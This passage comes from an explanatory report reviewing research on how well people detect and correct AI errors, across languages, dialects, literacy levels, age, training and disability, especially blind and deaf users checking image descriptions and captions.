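The gap between English and Mandarin is larger than the difference between 11% and 18%, because GPT-4o also used strong wording more often in Mandarin. Among answers with a certainty phrase, 42% in English and 80% in Mandarin were strongly worded. Multiplying the two percentages for each language gives about 5 confident wrong answers per 100 of these answers in English and 14 in Mandarin.

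That calculation covers only a minority of answers in both languages, because GPT-4o usually left out the phrase despite the examples. GPT-4o was also less accurate in Mandarin overall, with 76% of answers right compared with 81% in English. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since Rathi and colleagues used Google Translate to produce the Mandarin versions. The models date from 2024, so the figures don't measure how often a current model is confidently wrong in Mandarin.

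The findings about human readers are less likely to be out of date. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. All reported advanced proficiency. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". For each question, they chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves later.

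GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its certainty phrases were weak. Yet the bilingual participants relied on answers more often in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. Earlier linguistic research had found that Japanese speakers routinely use expressions such as "I think" and "maybe". Readers who expect such phrases in ordinary speech have little reason to take them as a warning that an answer may be wrong, so the extra hedging did not make them correspondingly more cautious.

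Rathi and colleagues also multiplied the last two columns of the table to estimate the chance that a person would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer. The result was 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. The estimate is rough because it combines people's choices on geography questions with a model's errors on exam questions. It also leaves out hedged answers, so the claim that hedging failed to protect Japanese readers depends on how they responded to weak phrases.

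Participants never saw the answers themselves, so the experiment measures how readily people accept an answer rather than their ability to detect a wrong one. Relying on the AI was also often sensible, because about 85% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to the exam questions were right and few people know facts such as the capital of Kiribati.

The same person can need more or less reassurance in one language than in another. A literal Japanese translation of an English hedge could be fluent and accurate but give readers less warning than the original. A company would have to test the wording on Japanese readers to find out.

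### Using AI in a second language

The bilingual participants in that experiment were highly proficient in both languages, but many people use AI in a language they know less well. They might miss errors, doubt their own reading when something looks wrong, or struggle to explain a correction to the system.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of whether people accept more errors in a second language. Forty-eight people, about 54% of them native English speakers, wrote a cover letter in English with an AI assistant that offered up to five continuations at a time. Two of every five continuations contained a planted spelling or grammar mistake. Native language had no significant effect on the share of accepted suggestions that contained mistakes, or on their number relative to the length of the letter.

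This does not show that second-language users in general detect errors as well as native speakers. All participants used English daily for work or study, and their average confidence in writing English was 4.5 out of 5. With about 26 native speakers and 22 others, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. The mistakes were ones that a spelling or grammar checker can find, and less fluent readers may have more trouble noticing a wrong meaning in good English.

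In interviews, the writers said they had noticed errors in the suggestions, so detecting them was not the main difficulty. Some avoided the faulty suggestions, while others accepted them and repaired them afterwards. The researchers' count of accepted mistakes includes those repaired later, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the writers noticed.

Evidence on self-doubt is more indirect. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with limited proficiency had great difficulty judging nuance in fluent AI text. They may well assume that an odd phrase is an idiom they haven't learned, while someone reading in their first language is more likely to trust the feeling that it is wrong.

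One response is to give people the knowledge to judge for themselves. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), non-native speakers wrote with new slang terms, and native speakers rated how well the writing suited its context:

| Help for the non-native writer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.44 |
| Definition by AI | 6.93 |
| Rewrite by AI | 7.06 |
| Dictionary without AI | 7.28 |
| Explanation by AI | 7.43 |

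Only the dictionary and the AI's explanation led to significantly higher ratings than no help. Native speakers' own writing scored 7.67. An explanation may help because writers can apply it to their own sentence, whereas they have to take a rewrite on trust. But all these comparisons are with unaided writing, and the uncertainty ranges for the explanation and the rewrite overlap, so the result doesn't establish that explaining works better than rewriting. The ratings also can't show whether writers would have recognised a bad explanation.

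People who notice an error still have to tell the system what is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' work on the fluency of prompts, the quality of a response depended more on how fully the request developed its content, and on its spelling and punctuation, than on its grammar or vocabulary. They suggest that rich vocabulary and good grammar add little once a request is understandable. If the same is true of corrections, one such as "wrong, is small screens, not girls" might work well despite its grammar.

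That is an extrapolation, because the experiment covered only the first request in each conversation, not any later corrections. Zhou and colleagues point out that a weaker first response leaves a user with more to clarify and correct. Even if every correction succeeds, people who write less fluently may need more rounds and more time to get the same result.

Users can avoid some of this difficulty by switching to their first language, if the system handles it well, but many don't try. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, nearly half of the multilingual writers used AI only in English, and 60% of those had never tried another language. Most respondents thought AI was weaker at grammar and idioms outside English, so some may have had good reason to stay with English. However, someone with limited English may find a slightly worse answer in their first language more useful,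 because they can check it.

### Non-standard dialects

Researchers have hardly measured whether speakers of non-standard dialects detect AI errors at a different rate from other users. The closest work measures how much people like a chatbot. *Finding A Voice* (2025) tested chatbots that wrote or spoke in African American English. The written version did no better than one in standard American English, even among people who speak the dialect. In spoken conversations, however, participants preferred an African American voice. Participants judged the conversations as outside observers, and the study did not measure whether they noticed mistakes.

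Many dialect speakers also learned to read the standard language at school. Even if AI makes more errors for them, there is no obvious reason they would miss a larger share of the factual errors in a standard English answer.

Speakers of a dialect may be the best judges of AI mistakes about their own words. In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working now. If an AI summarises a message containing that phrase as "she is working", the summary is fluent but wrong. The person who wrote the message can spot the error at once if they see the summary, but a recipient who doesn't know the dialect probably can't.

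Users who know what they meant may still not correct the AI's mistake. Someone who blames their own dialect for a bad summary of their message may rewrite the message in standard English instead. Many people in Liang and Wassink's survey blamed themselves in this way for failures of speech technology.

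## Literacy, schooling and knowledge of AI

People who speak the same language still differ in how well they read it, how easily they find information on a computer and how much they know about AI. These are separate skills that help with different steps of oversight.

### Three kinds of literacy

Reading literacy, the ability to understand and use written text, matters at most of the steps because most AI output is text, and so is most of the evidence for checking it. Sometimes careful reading is enough to raise suspicion. For one question in an experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot wrongly named the *Anopheles* mosquito as the single man-eating animal that had caused the most deaths. A careful reader can notice that this is not a single animal and that mosquitoes don't eat people. But careful reading alone doesn't supply the right answer,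 a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century.

Digital literacy is the ability to find, judge and use information with digital tools. It helps people open the evidence for an AI's answer and choose a reliable source to check it against. It also helps them fix and report mistakes, which may depend on finding a version history or a feedback form.

AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems do, where they fail and how to judge their output. It mainly helps people suspect mistakes. Someone who knows that chatbots can invent references has a reason to look one up even when it seems normal. AI literacy can also help people correct a mistake when the fix is to give the AI a better instruction. Knowing the right answer usually takes knowledge of the subject, which AI literacy doesn't provide.

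Strength in one skill does not make up for weakness in another. A person who reads with difficulty may know that a claim needs checking and find the right source, but still not understand the source well enough to compare it with the AI's answer. They could ask a chatbot to simplify the source, but they would then depend on a second AI output they can't check.

Schooling is a rough guide to all three skills. It may also affect how many errors people receive, since chatbots have answered less accurately when given a biography of a user with little schooling. Studies of AI users often recruit highly educated people. About two-thirds of the participants in *The Decision to Verify* had a degree, and participants had to read questions and answers on a screen, so the results may not apply to adults who struggle to read.

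### What predicted a right answer when the chatbot was wrong

Yazan and colleagues recruited 199 people online, aged 19 to 78, and asked them six factual multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another AI, while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Afterwards, they rated their trust in chatbots and their "chatbot literacy", meaning how familiar they were with seven items related to AI.

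The table gives odds ratios calculated from the paper's statistical models. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A ratio of 1.51 means that the odds were 1.51 times as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a rating, which would raise a 30% chance of being right to about 39%.

| Participant's rating | Odds ratio when the chatbot was wrong | Odds ratio when the chatbot was right |
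|---|---|---|
| Chatbot literacy | 1.51 | 0.86 (not significant) |
| Trust in chatbots | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 0.64 | 1.42 |
| How hard the question was for the chatbot | 2.48 | 0.21 |

People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they accepted more answers of both kinds. The same was true of people who felt familiar with the topic. People with higher chatbot literacy did better when the chatbot was wrong, but showed no clear difference when it was right.

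However, more literate participants may not have noticed more errors, since they were not significantly less likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer. Each question also had two other wrong options, and literacy may have helped mainly by steering people who rejected the chatbot's answer away from those. The estimates are too imprecise to tell.

Literacy also did not significantly predict whether people checked, but trust did. People with more trust were much less likely to open ordinary websites. Checking was largely a personal habit, as 82 participants opened such sites for all six questions and 63 for none.

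Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, such as whether Colombia or Venezuela has more plant species, so a search could easily turn up support for the wrong answer. Searching would probably help more with typical questions. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore come from other traits they share rather than from consulting other AI tools.

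These are associations, and cause and effect may be reversed in some of them. Participants rated the difficulty of each question after answering it, so someone who had just caught a mistake by the chatbot would naturally say that the question was hard for it. Older people tended to report lower chatbot literacy, and the models did not include age or education, so part of the apparent benefit of literacy could come from either.

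### Self-rated ability and age

Surveys can reach many more people than experiments, but they usually record what people believe about their own ability. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, of whom 1,533 used AI chatbots. Respondents said how far they agreed that they could recognise errors in language technologies, a category that also includes translation tools and voice assistants. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

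| Age | Chatbot users | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 491 | 0.54 |
| 35–54 | 498 | 0.56 |
| 55–64 | 304 | 0.39 |
| 65 and over | 240 | −0.10 |

Users over 65 were the only group that leaned towards saying they could not recognise errors, but nobody tested whether they were right. People can't count the errors they miss, so a high self-rating can come from skill or from never having noticed an error. Older users might also be more modest, or have a better idea of how hard the task is.

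Savoldi and colleagues found another sign that such ratings partly measure confidence. Respondents with training in AI rated their literacy higher than those without it, but the difference was smaller for women than for men. They cite earlier research in which women rated their digital skills lower than men did, a gap that did not always match actual performance. The survey's respondents were volunteers, and 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of the Italian population.

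The effects of age and experience with AI are easy to confuse. In the survey, the odds of using chatbots were about 0.11 times as high for people over 65 as for people under 35. Adjusting for experience with five older language technologies, such as machine translation, raised the ratio only to 0.15, so experience with those tools explains little of the gap in use. The survey did not measure error detection, so whether such experience explains any gap in detecting errors is unknown.

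More practice with chatbots would not necessarily make older people better at checking the answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, frequent users reported higher literacy but also more trust, and the two were linked to opposite results when the chatbot was wrong. Older people can also have an advantage if they have long experience of the subject.

### Confidence after using AI

Users who think they have done well have little reason to look for mistakes. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own results after working with ChatGPT. Participants answered 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, then estimated how many they had got right. The first study had 246 participants, all using ChatGPT. The second had 452, about half of whom worked without ChatGPT,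 and promised participants a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three points, but they still overestimated their scores by almost four. In the second study, people without AI overestimated by just as much, so the headline of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, goes further than that study supports. The first study did find that people overestimated more with AI, but only by comparing them with people who had taken the test in an earlier experiment.

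Knowing which answers are doubtful helps people find mistakes more than correctly estimating how many they got right. Participants rated their confidence after each problem, and these ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well with and without AI. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance. But ChatGPT users in the second study were more confident in their wrong answers, rating them 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for people working alone.

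The weakest participants did not seem to be especially poor judges of their work with AI. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. This looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled to overrate themselves most, but part of such a gap arises by chance, since bad luck lowers a score without changing the estimate. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this and found the effect among people working alone but not among those using ChatGPT.

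The ChatGPT users also rated their own AI literacy. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. Critical appraisal, the part of the questionnaire closest to judging AI output, correlated more weakly with overestimation, at 0.10 and 0.14, and only the second correlation was statistically significant. In the second study, people who reported more technical understanding were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

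In the press release, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The studies can't show that literacy causes overconfidence. People rated their own literacy and estimated their own scores, so a tendency to rate oneself highly would raise both. Knowing how a language model works is also a different skill from spotting a flaw in a particular argument.

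This result is compatible with the benefit of chatbot literacy in *The Decision to Verify*, which appeared only when the chatbot was wrong. When Yazan and colleagues combined all the questions, literacy no longer significantly predicted accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between technical understanding and people's total scores on problems that ChatGPT alone solved about two-thirds of the time.

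People underestimate themselves in some tasks. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would answer correctly in a final test. On average, they underestimated their scores by between half a question and one question in every condition.

### Teaching people about AI

If more literate people cope better with wrong answers, teaching AI literacy might help people who know less about AI. Two studies in schools reached different results.

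In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Students spent about four minutes on the longer one, which explained how ChatGPT works, described its limitations, showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. The control group read only a brief general introduction. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

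In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 French pupils, most aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of the pupils learned how chatbots work and fail. They also practised judging whether a prompt would produce a useful answer, evaluating the answer, and revising the prompt or continuing the conversation. Two days later, all the pupils did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise suggested a prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

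In the last two rows of this table, the first figure is for students without the training and the second for those with it. The Estonian students accepted or rejected solutions, and the French pupils accepted or rejected prompts.

| | Estonian students | French pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | About four minutes of reading | Two hours, including practice |
| Test | Maths puzzles with fixed solutions, straight afterwards | Science exercises with a live chatbot, two days later |
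| Rejected bad solutions or prompts | 44% → 51% | 33% → 49% |
| Rejected good solutions or prompts | 19% → 37% | 21% → 26% |

In Estonia, only the increase in false alarms was statistically significant. Calculated from the group averages, sensitivity (d′) was 0.73 for the control group and 0.37 for the students who read the longer text. The readers had become more suspicious, but apparently no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With so few students, the result is very uncertain. The true effect on accepting wrong solutions could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13.

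The French pupils rejected significantly more bad prompts after the workshop but did not reject significantly more good ones. When they did accept a bad prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They were also more accurate in judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were modestly higher, 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

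Practice could explain much of the contrast between the Estonian and French results. The Estonian students read that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and then spent no longer than the control group deciding whether to use each solution. They also did not report knowing significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they had already heard the warnings. The French pupils practised what to do with a doubtful prompt or answer, although on topics other than those in the test exercises.

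The French pupils could also ask the chatbot again when they doubted an answer, whereas the Estonian students had to solve the puzzle unaided. Both groups together rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among the four options they then saw would have succeeded 25% of the time. Even if a lesson had taught these students to doubt every wrong solution, most would still have been unable to correct the error.

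The workshop result is limited evidence about detecting AI errors, because noticing that a prompt lacks information is different from noticing a false statement in a finished answer, and the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources. Pupils who took the workshop scored higher than the control group on sensitivity, a measure of how well they told good prompts from bad ones (0.53 compared with 0.28), but the difference was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have helped pupils act on their doubts more than it helped them recognise bad prompts.

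Timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The experiment also can't show whether the new habits lasted longer than two days.

The length of the training does not fully explain its effect either. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made participants less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. But in the trial that Sánchez describes, 20 hours of training did not protect doctors from planted errors.

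A general instruction to distrust AI seems a poor substitute for training. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article from the TRR 318 research project at Paderborn University, describes two experiments in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Teaching people about particular kinds of AI error could help them know where to look for mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes plain reports on how a model can be expected to behave, since few users know what a score of 85% on a technical test means for their own questions. It also recommends fitting lessons to what users already know and making them widely accessible.

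Self-ratings are a poor way to judge whether such lessons work. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI barely correlated with their scores on the exercises (0.01).

Getting people to take in a lesson is also hard. Just over half of the chatbot users in the Italian survey had received no training in AI, formal or informal. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. Outside an experiment, many users would skip such a text, and people who read with difficulty would get the least from it.

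## Disability and access to evidence

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can usually open a source and compare the two. Many disabled people use AI because they can't access the source themselves, so they depend on the tool for the information they would need to check it. A blind person who photographs a letter for an app to read aloud can't look at the letter to check the reading. A deaf person following automatic captions can't replay the speech and listen for a misheard word.

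According to *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), the risks of AI errors grow when a user can't access the AI's input or output, because the user then can't check for errors either. The obstacle comes at the first step of oversight, access to evidence. But few disabled users have no other evidence. Many blind people have some sight, many deaf people hear some sound, and people can also draw on memory, touch and each other.

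### How blind people check an app's answer

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in September and October 2023 about phone apps that describe what is in front of the camera. All 26 used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that reads text and identifies objects. Seven also used Be My AI, then a new feature that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write longer descriptions. The participants described four main ways of checking a result.

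Many participants tried the apps on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. People learn from such tests what an app is bad at. Several participants had learned that text readers mistake "m" for "rn", so they automatically understood "dot corn" as "dot com". But testing an app on familiar objects doesn't show whether a particular description of an unfamiliar one is right, and people need the app most for unfamiliar things. Participants also avoided tasks they couldn't check, such as looking for stains on clothes, which protected them from errors but meant they went without the app's help.

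Touch and sound can expose some mistakes. One participant could tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking the can. Another heard an app describe a package as possibly an ice pop, but knew by feel that it was corn on the cob. This works if the person has handled the thing before and the wrong answer would feel or sound different. People can't check print on paper or a sign across the street this way.

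Asking a sighted person is often the most reliable check. A participant who worked in a school doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never come across one in a staff room before. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there, which kept the participant from rejecting a correct description. But somebody has to be available, and the blind person may have to show them something private. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI to identify products. When personal privacy mattered most, 48 of them said they would rely mostly or almost always on AI alone.

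Participants also compared apps. When two apps disagreed about whether an object in a photograph of a room was a clock or a hat, the participant knew that at least one was wrong, but not which. Another participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but Seeing AI couldn't help because it reads text and the buttons had symbols. Agreement between apps can also mislead, since one bad photograph may cause both to make the same mistake. Some people found better evidence without using the camera. One asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone and learned that the answer was wrong by dialling it and reaching the school counsellor.

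A misread date shows how an error can get past all four checks. A work document gave a deadline as "10/01", meaning 10 January, and Seeing AI read it out as October 1st. The app may have recognised every character correctly and still confused the day with the month. (Alharbi and colleagues describe the two formats the wrong way round, but the example is clear.) Touch is no help with a printed date, and a second app or a sighted American colleague might also read it as October. Someone looking at the page would at least see that the date was ambiguous and could look for another date there to learn the format. The listener heard only a definite date, so had no reason to question it.

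Noticing a mistake didn't always lead to a correction. Be My AI described one participant's white cane as a hiking pole, and continued to do so after the participant asked whether it might be a cane. Reporting errors also takes work. One participant described having to find the feedback form, fetch a keyboard and type everything out, and thought companies should pay for that work.

The apps have changed a great deal since 2023. In the March 2025 survey by Garg and colleagues, 66 of the 86 respondents used Be My AI to identify products. One of the 15 blind and low-vision people in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) recalled that Be My AI was very bad with numbers at first but had become much better. The interviews are therefore useful for learning how people check the apps' answers, but they are a poor guide to how often today's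 apps fail and can't show how many errors the checks miss.

### How many errors blind people find

The claim that blind people catch only about half of an AI's recognition errors comes from one small experiment. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) sent a phone and 15 groceries to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The researchers first read out the list of groceries. Participants then picked up one item at a time, photographed it, heard the app's label, and said whether the label was right and how certain they were. They went through all 15 items twice.

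The app was right 76% of the time. On average, each participant found 49% of its errors.

| Participant's decision | Average number per person | Share made with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct label | 21.83 | 90% |
| Accepted a wrong label | 3.67 | 84% |
| Rejected a wrong label | 3.17 | 76% |
| Rejected a correct label | 0.83 | 40% |

These averages imply a false-alarm rate of about 4% and a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.7. The participants were much better than chance at telling right labels from wrong ones, but they were strongly biased towards accepting the labels they heard. They were nearly as certain when they accepted a wrong label as when they accepted a right one, so their confidence was little help in spotting the errors they had missed. Eight of the 12 said afterwards that finding errors had not been difficult.

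The average probably mixes errors that were easy to notice with others that were almost impossible to catch. One participant knew at once that diced tomatoes were not chicken broth, because broth moves more like a liquid. Coca-Cola and Diet Coke are harder to tell apart because their cans are the same size and shape. Another participant discovered an error only when the app called two cans of sparkling water "apricot" when one had to be mango. If the groceries had all differed in shape and weight, the detection rate would presumably have been much higher.

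Practice didn't help in the short run. Participants found 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, which is not a significant difference. They decided faster the second time but were less certain, partly because the app had given different labels to the same object.

The experiment is good evidence that people can miss many errors while feeling confident. The figure of one half is not a general detection rate for blind people, because it comes from only 12 participants, four of whom had some useful sight, and from an app that the researchers built for the experiment, which gave only short labels such as "diced tomatoes". Hong and Kacorri expect the long descriptions that newer apps write to make errors harder to detect. Garg and colleagues repeat the figure as "half", with the same explanation about similar shapes. The figure is also easy to confuse with a result for speech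 recognition. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* cites a study in which sighted people missed about half of the errors when they listened to the text at 200 words per minute.

### Photographs that the user can't inspect

A blind user often can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the AI or from the photograph. To measure how much the photograph matters, Garg and colleagues used 1,859 pictures of products taken by blind people and worked out by hand what each one showed. They kept only pictures that human reviewers could identify, then asked four AI models to describe them.

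The best model, GPT-4.1, identified the product correctly in 98% of the clear pictures. Its accuracy fell to 75% when pictures had flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation, and to 69% when they had more than one flaw. OpenAI has since released much better models, so error rates may now be lower for both clear and flawed pictures.

A flawed photograph makes the AI more likely to be wrong, and the person who took it may not know about the flaw. Survey respondents rated their confidence in knowing why a photograph wasn't good enough at 2.39 on average, between "slightly" and "somewhat" confident. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident. A sighted person who gets an odd answer can look at the picture, see, for example, that a thumb covers the label, and take another.

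The most common problem in the survey was a description that was accurate but left out something important, such as the shade of a lipstick or the kind of beans in a tin. People usually notice this because they asked for that detail and didn't get it. Partly correct answers are more dangerous. An AI called tinned pears peaches, which one respondent's husband is allergic to, and another called frozen shrimp chicken. Such errors are hard to notice because the answer is close to what the person expected, and a tin of pears feels the same as a tin of peaches.

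More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person, and 39 would mostly or almost always use AI alone to read a medicine label. Some recognized wrong medicine names from what they already knew. One heard the name of a medicine they had never had, and another noticed that a prescription was taking too long to finish and called the pharmacy. The second person detected the error only after living with its effects for some time.

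### Correct descriptions with gaps in them

A description can be accurate and still leave a blind person unable to check a piece of work. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3D models, digital shapes that people edit and print as solid objects. The first author is blind and works with such models through spoken descriptions. In a pilot, 12 sighted people described models to him, and the researchers turned the participants' best ways of explaining a shape into scripts.

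Ten blind and low-vision people then listened to a researcher play an AI assistant by reading from these scripts. They could ask questions, and they made a clay copy of each model to show how they understood it. At the end they had to request one change to the design. No AI was involved, so invented details could not have caused any difficulty.

Participants generally formed a good overall impression of the models. Six of the ten got stuck when they had to request a change, because they realised they didn't know what was already there. One wanted to add claws to a dragon and wasn't sure whether it had any. Another assumed a model of a court building had writing on it, which the description had never mentioned. They hadn't noticed these gaps while listening or working the clay.

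Kim and colleagues call this the use-to-editing gap. A person needs less information to know roughly what an object looks like than to change it safely. A safe change requires knowing about every feature it might affect, including features the person hasn't thought to ask about. The researchers argue that tests of accuracy alone can't reveal the problem, because a description can omit a needed feature even if every sentence in it is true.

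Part of the gap came from the set-up. The researchers had to keep to their scripts, but a real AI assistant could say whether the dragon had claws if someone asked. Only two of the ten participants had made 3D models before. The study also had no comparison group of sighted people working from the same words, who might have forgotten the claws too. The finding that people don't notice something is missing if nobody has mentioned it probably holds more widely, but the size of the effect is unknown.

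### Ratings of image descriptions and captions

Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, report a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled AI users in the United States. They collected the answers between July and October 2025 and published the results in March 2026. People who used AI for image descriptions or captions rated how accurate these were:

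| | Disabled users | Nondisabled users |
|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions "mostly accurate" | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Image descriptions "somewhat accurate" | 25.9% | 32% |
| Captions "mostly accurate" | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Captions "somewhat accurate" | 44.5% | 37% |

Disabled users had a better opinion of image descriptions than nondisabled users did, but a worse opinion of captions. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in image descriptions. This is plausible because a wrongly transcribed word often makes a sentence nonsensical, and a deaf viewer can also follow faces, gestures and whatever sound they hear. A wrong description of a picture the user can't see may still be coherent.

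The comparison with nondisabled users fits this reading for image descriptions, since sighted people can look at the picture and see what the AI got wrong. It fits badly for captions, because most nondisabled users can hear the speech and so are best placed to notice a wrong word, yet they gave captions the higher ratings. Perhaps they seldom check the captions against the speech because they don't depend on captions.

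About 43% of the disabled participants, roughly 460 people, used AI captions, but only 88 people in the whole survey were deaf or hard of hearing. At least four in five of the disabled caption users therefore belonged to other groups, such as people with chronic illnesses or mental health conditions, so the group's ratings are weak evidence of how well deaf people detect errors.

Different needs and uses could also explain the pattern. A blind person may compare an image description with having no description at all, while a sighted person compares it with the picture. They may also ask for different things. A blind person might want the name on a package, and a sighted person a caption for a holiday photograph. Someone who relies on captions in a work meeting suffers more from each error than someone who has them on in the background, and may judge the captions more harshly as a result.

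Disabled users rated image descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, but were about twice as likely to report harm from them. Ninety-one disabled and 15 nondisabled users reported a mistake that had hurt them or made life harder, or roughly 19% and 9% of those in each group who used the tools. For captions, the shares were about 16% and 6%.

Two of these incidents show how much detecting an error can depend on luck or on another person. One user asked an AI to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and it told the user to chew four tablets twice a day. The user noticed the mistake because the instructions didn't fit a medicine applied to the skin. If the AI had invented a plausible number of daily applications, nothing would have seemed wrong. Another user had AI help with tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The AI gave very wrong information that would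 have led to serious filing mistakes, and the user discovered this only by checking with a person.

Caption errors can be just as hard to notice. One person's captions showed the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony, and the sentence would have made sense with either date.

### What deaf viewers' ratings measure

A study of television captions gives another reason not to treat ratings as a measure of detection. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 regular caption users, about 85% of them deaf, hard of hearing or with some hearing loss. Participants watched short clips from live television and rated the captions from 1 to 7. Some were the original broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, and others came from speech recognition software. The researchers showed both kinds in sync with the speech and delayed, typically by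 7 to 12 seconds for the broadcast captions and 2 seconds for the automatic ones.

| | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Average word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Quality rating, in time with speech | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality rating, delayed | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Correlation of word error rate with rating | −0.69 | −0.39 |

The broadcast captions had about twice as many word errors as the other captions, but viewers rated them almost equally when both were in time with the speech. Many of the broadcast errors were missing passages. A viewer who can't hear the speech may have no sign that anything is missing, although the study didn't test this. Some errors were trivial, and viewers may have noticed them without minding.

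Delay lowered the ratings even though the text was the same. People in the survey by Silverman and colleagues rated accuracy rather than overall quality, but delay might have made the captions seem less accurate too.

Ratings of the automatic captions correlated only weakly with the number of errors. Viewers may have overlooked some mistakes because the wrong words read naturally, as when "flower" becomes "flour". The error rates of the automatic captions also varied less from clip to clip, which by itself weakens a correlation. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to ask viewers to mark the errors they notice, but Thompson and colleagues asked only for ratings of quality and understanding.

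### Dyslexia, intellectual disability and other cognitive disabilities

No study seems to have measured what share of AI errors people with dyslexia or an intellectual disability detect. Research on AI and cognitive disability has mostly asked whether a tool helps someone read or write. *LaMPost* (2022), for example, describes an early AI tool that helped adults with dyslexia write emails. Its designers worried that machine-written text might take control away from the writer, which is a separate issue from whether the writer would notice a mistake in it.

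A reading specialist consulted for *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a paper on adapting school texts, said that dyslexic readers may understand an idea well but need more time to decode and keep track of dense writing. In the model of delegating and checking, such a reader has normal skill at finding errors but needs more time for each check. The model therefore predicts less checking, and a test with no time limit would miss the problem. Software that reads text aloud might save much of the extra time.

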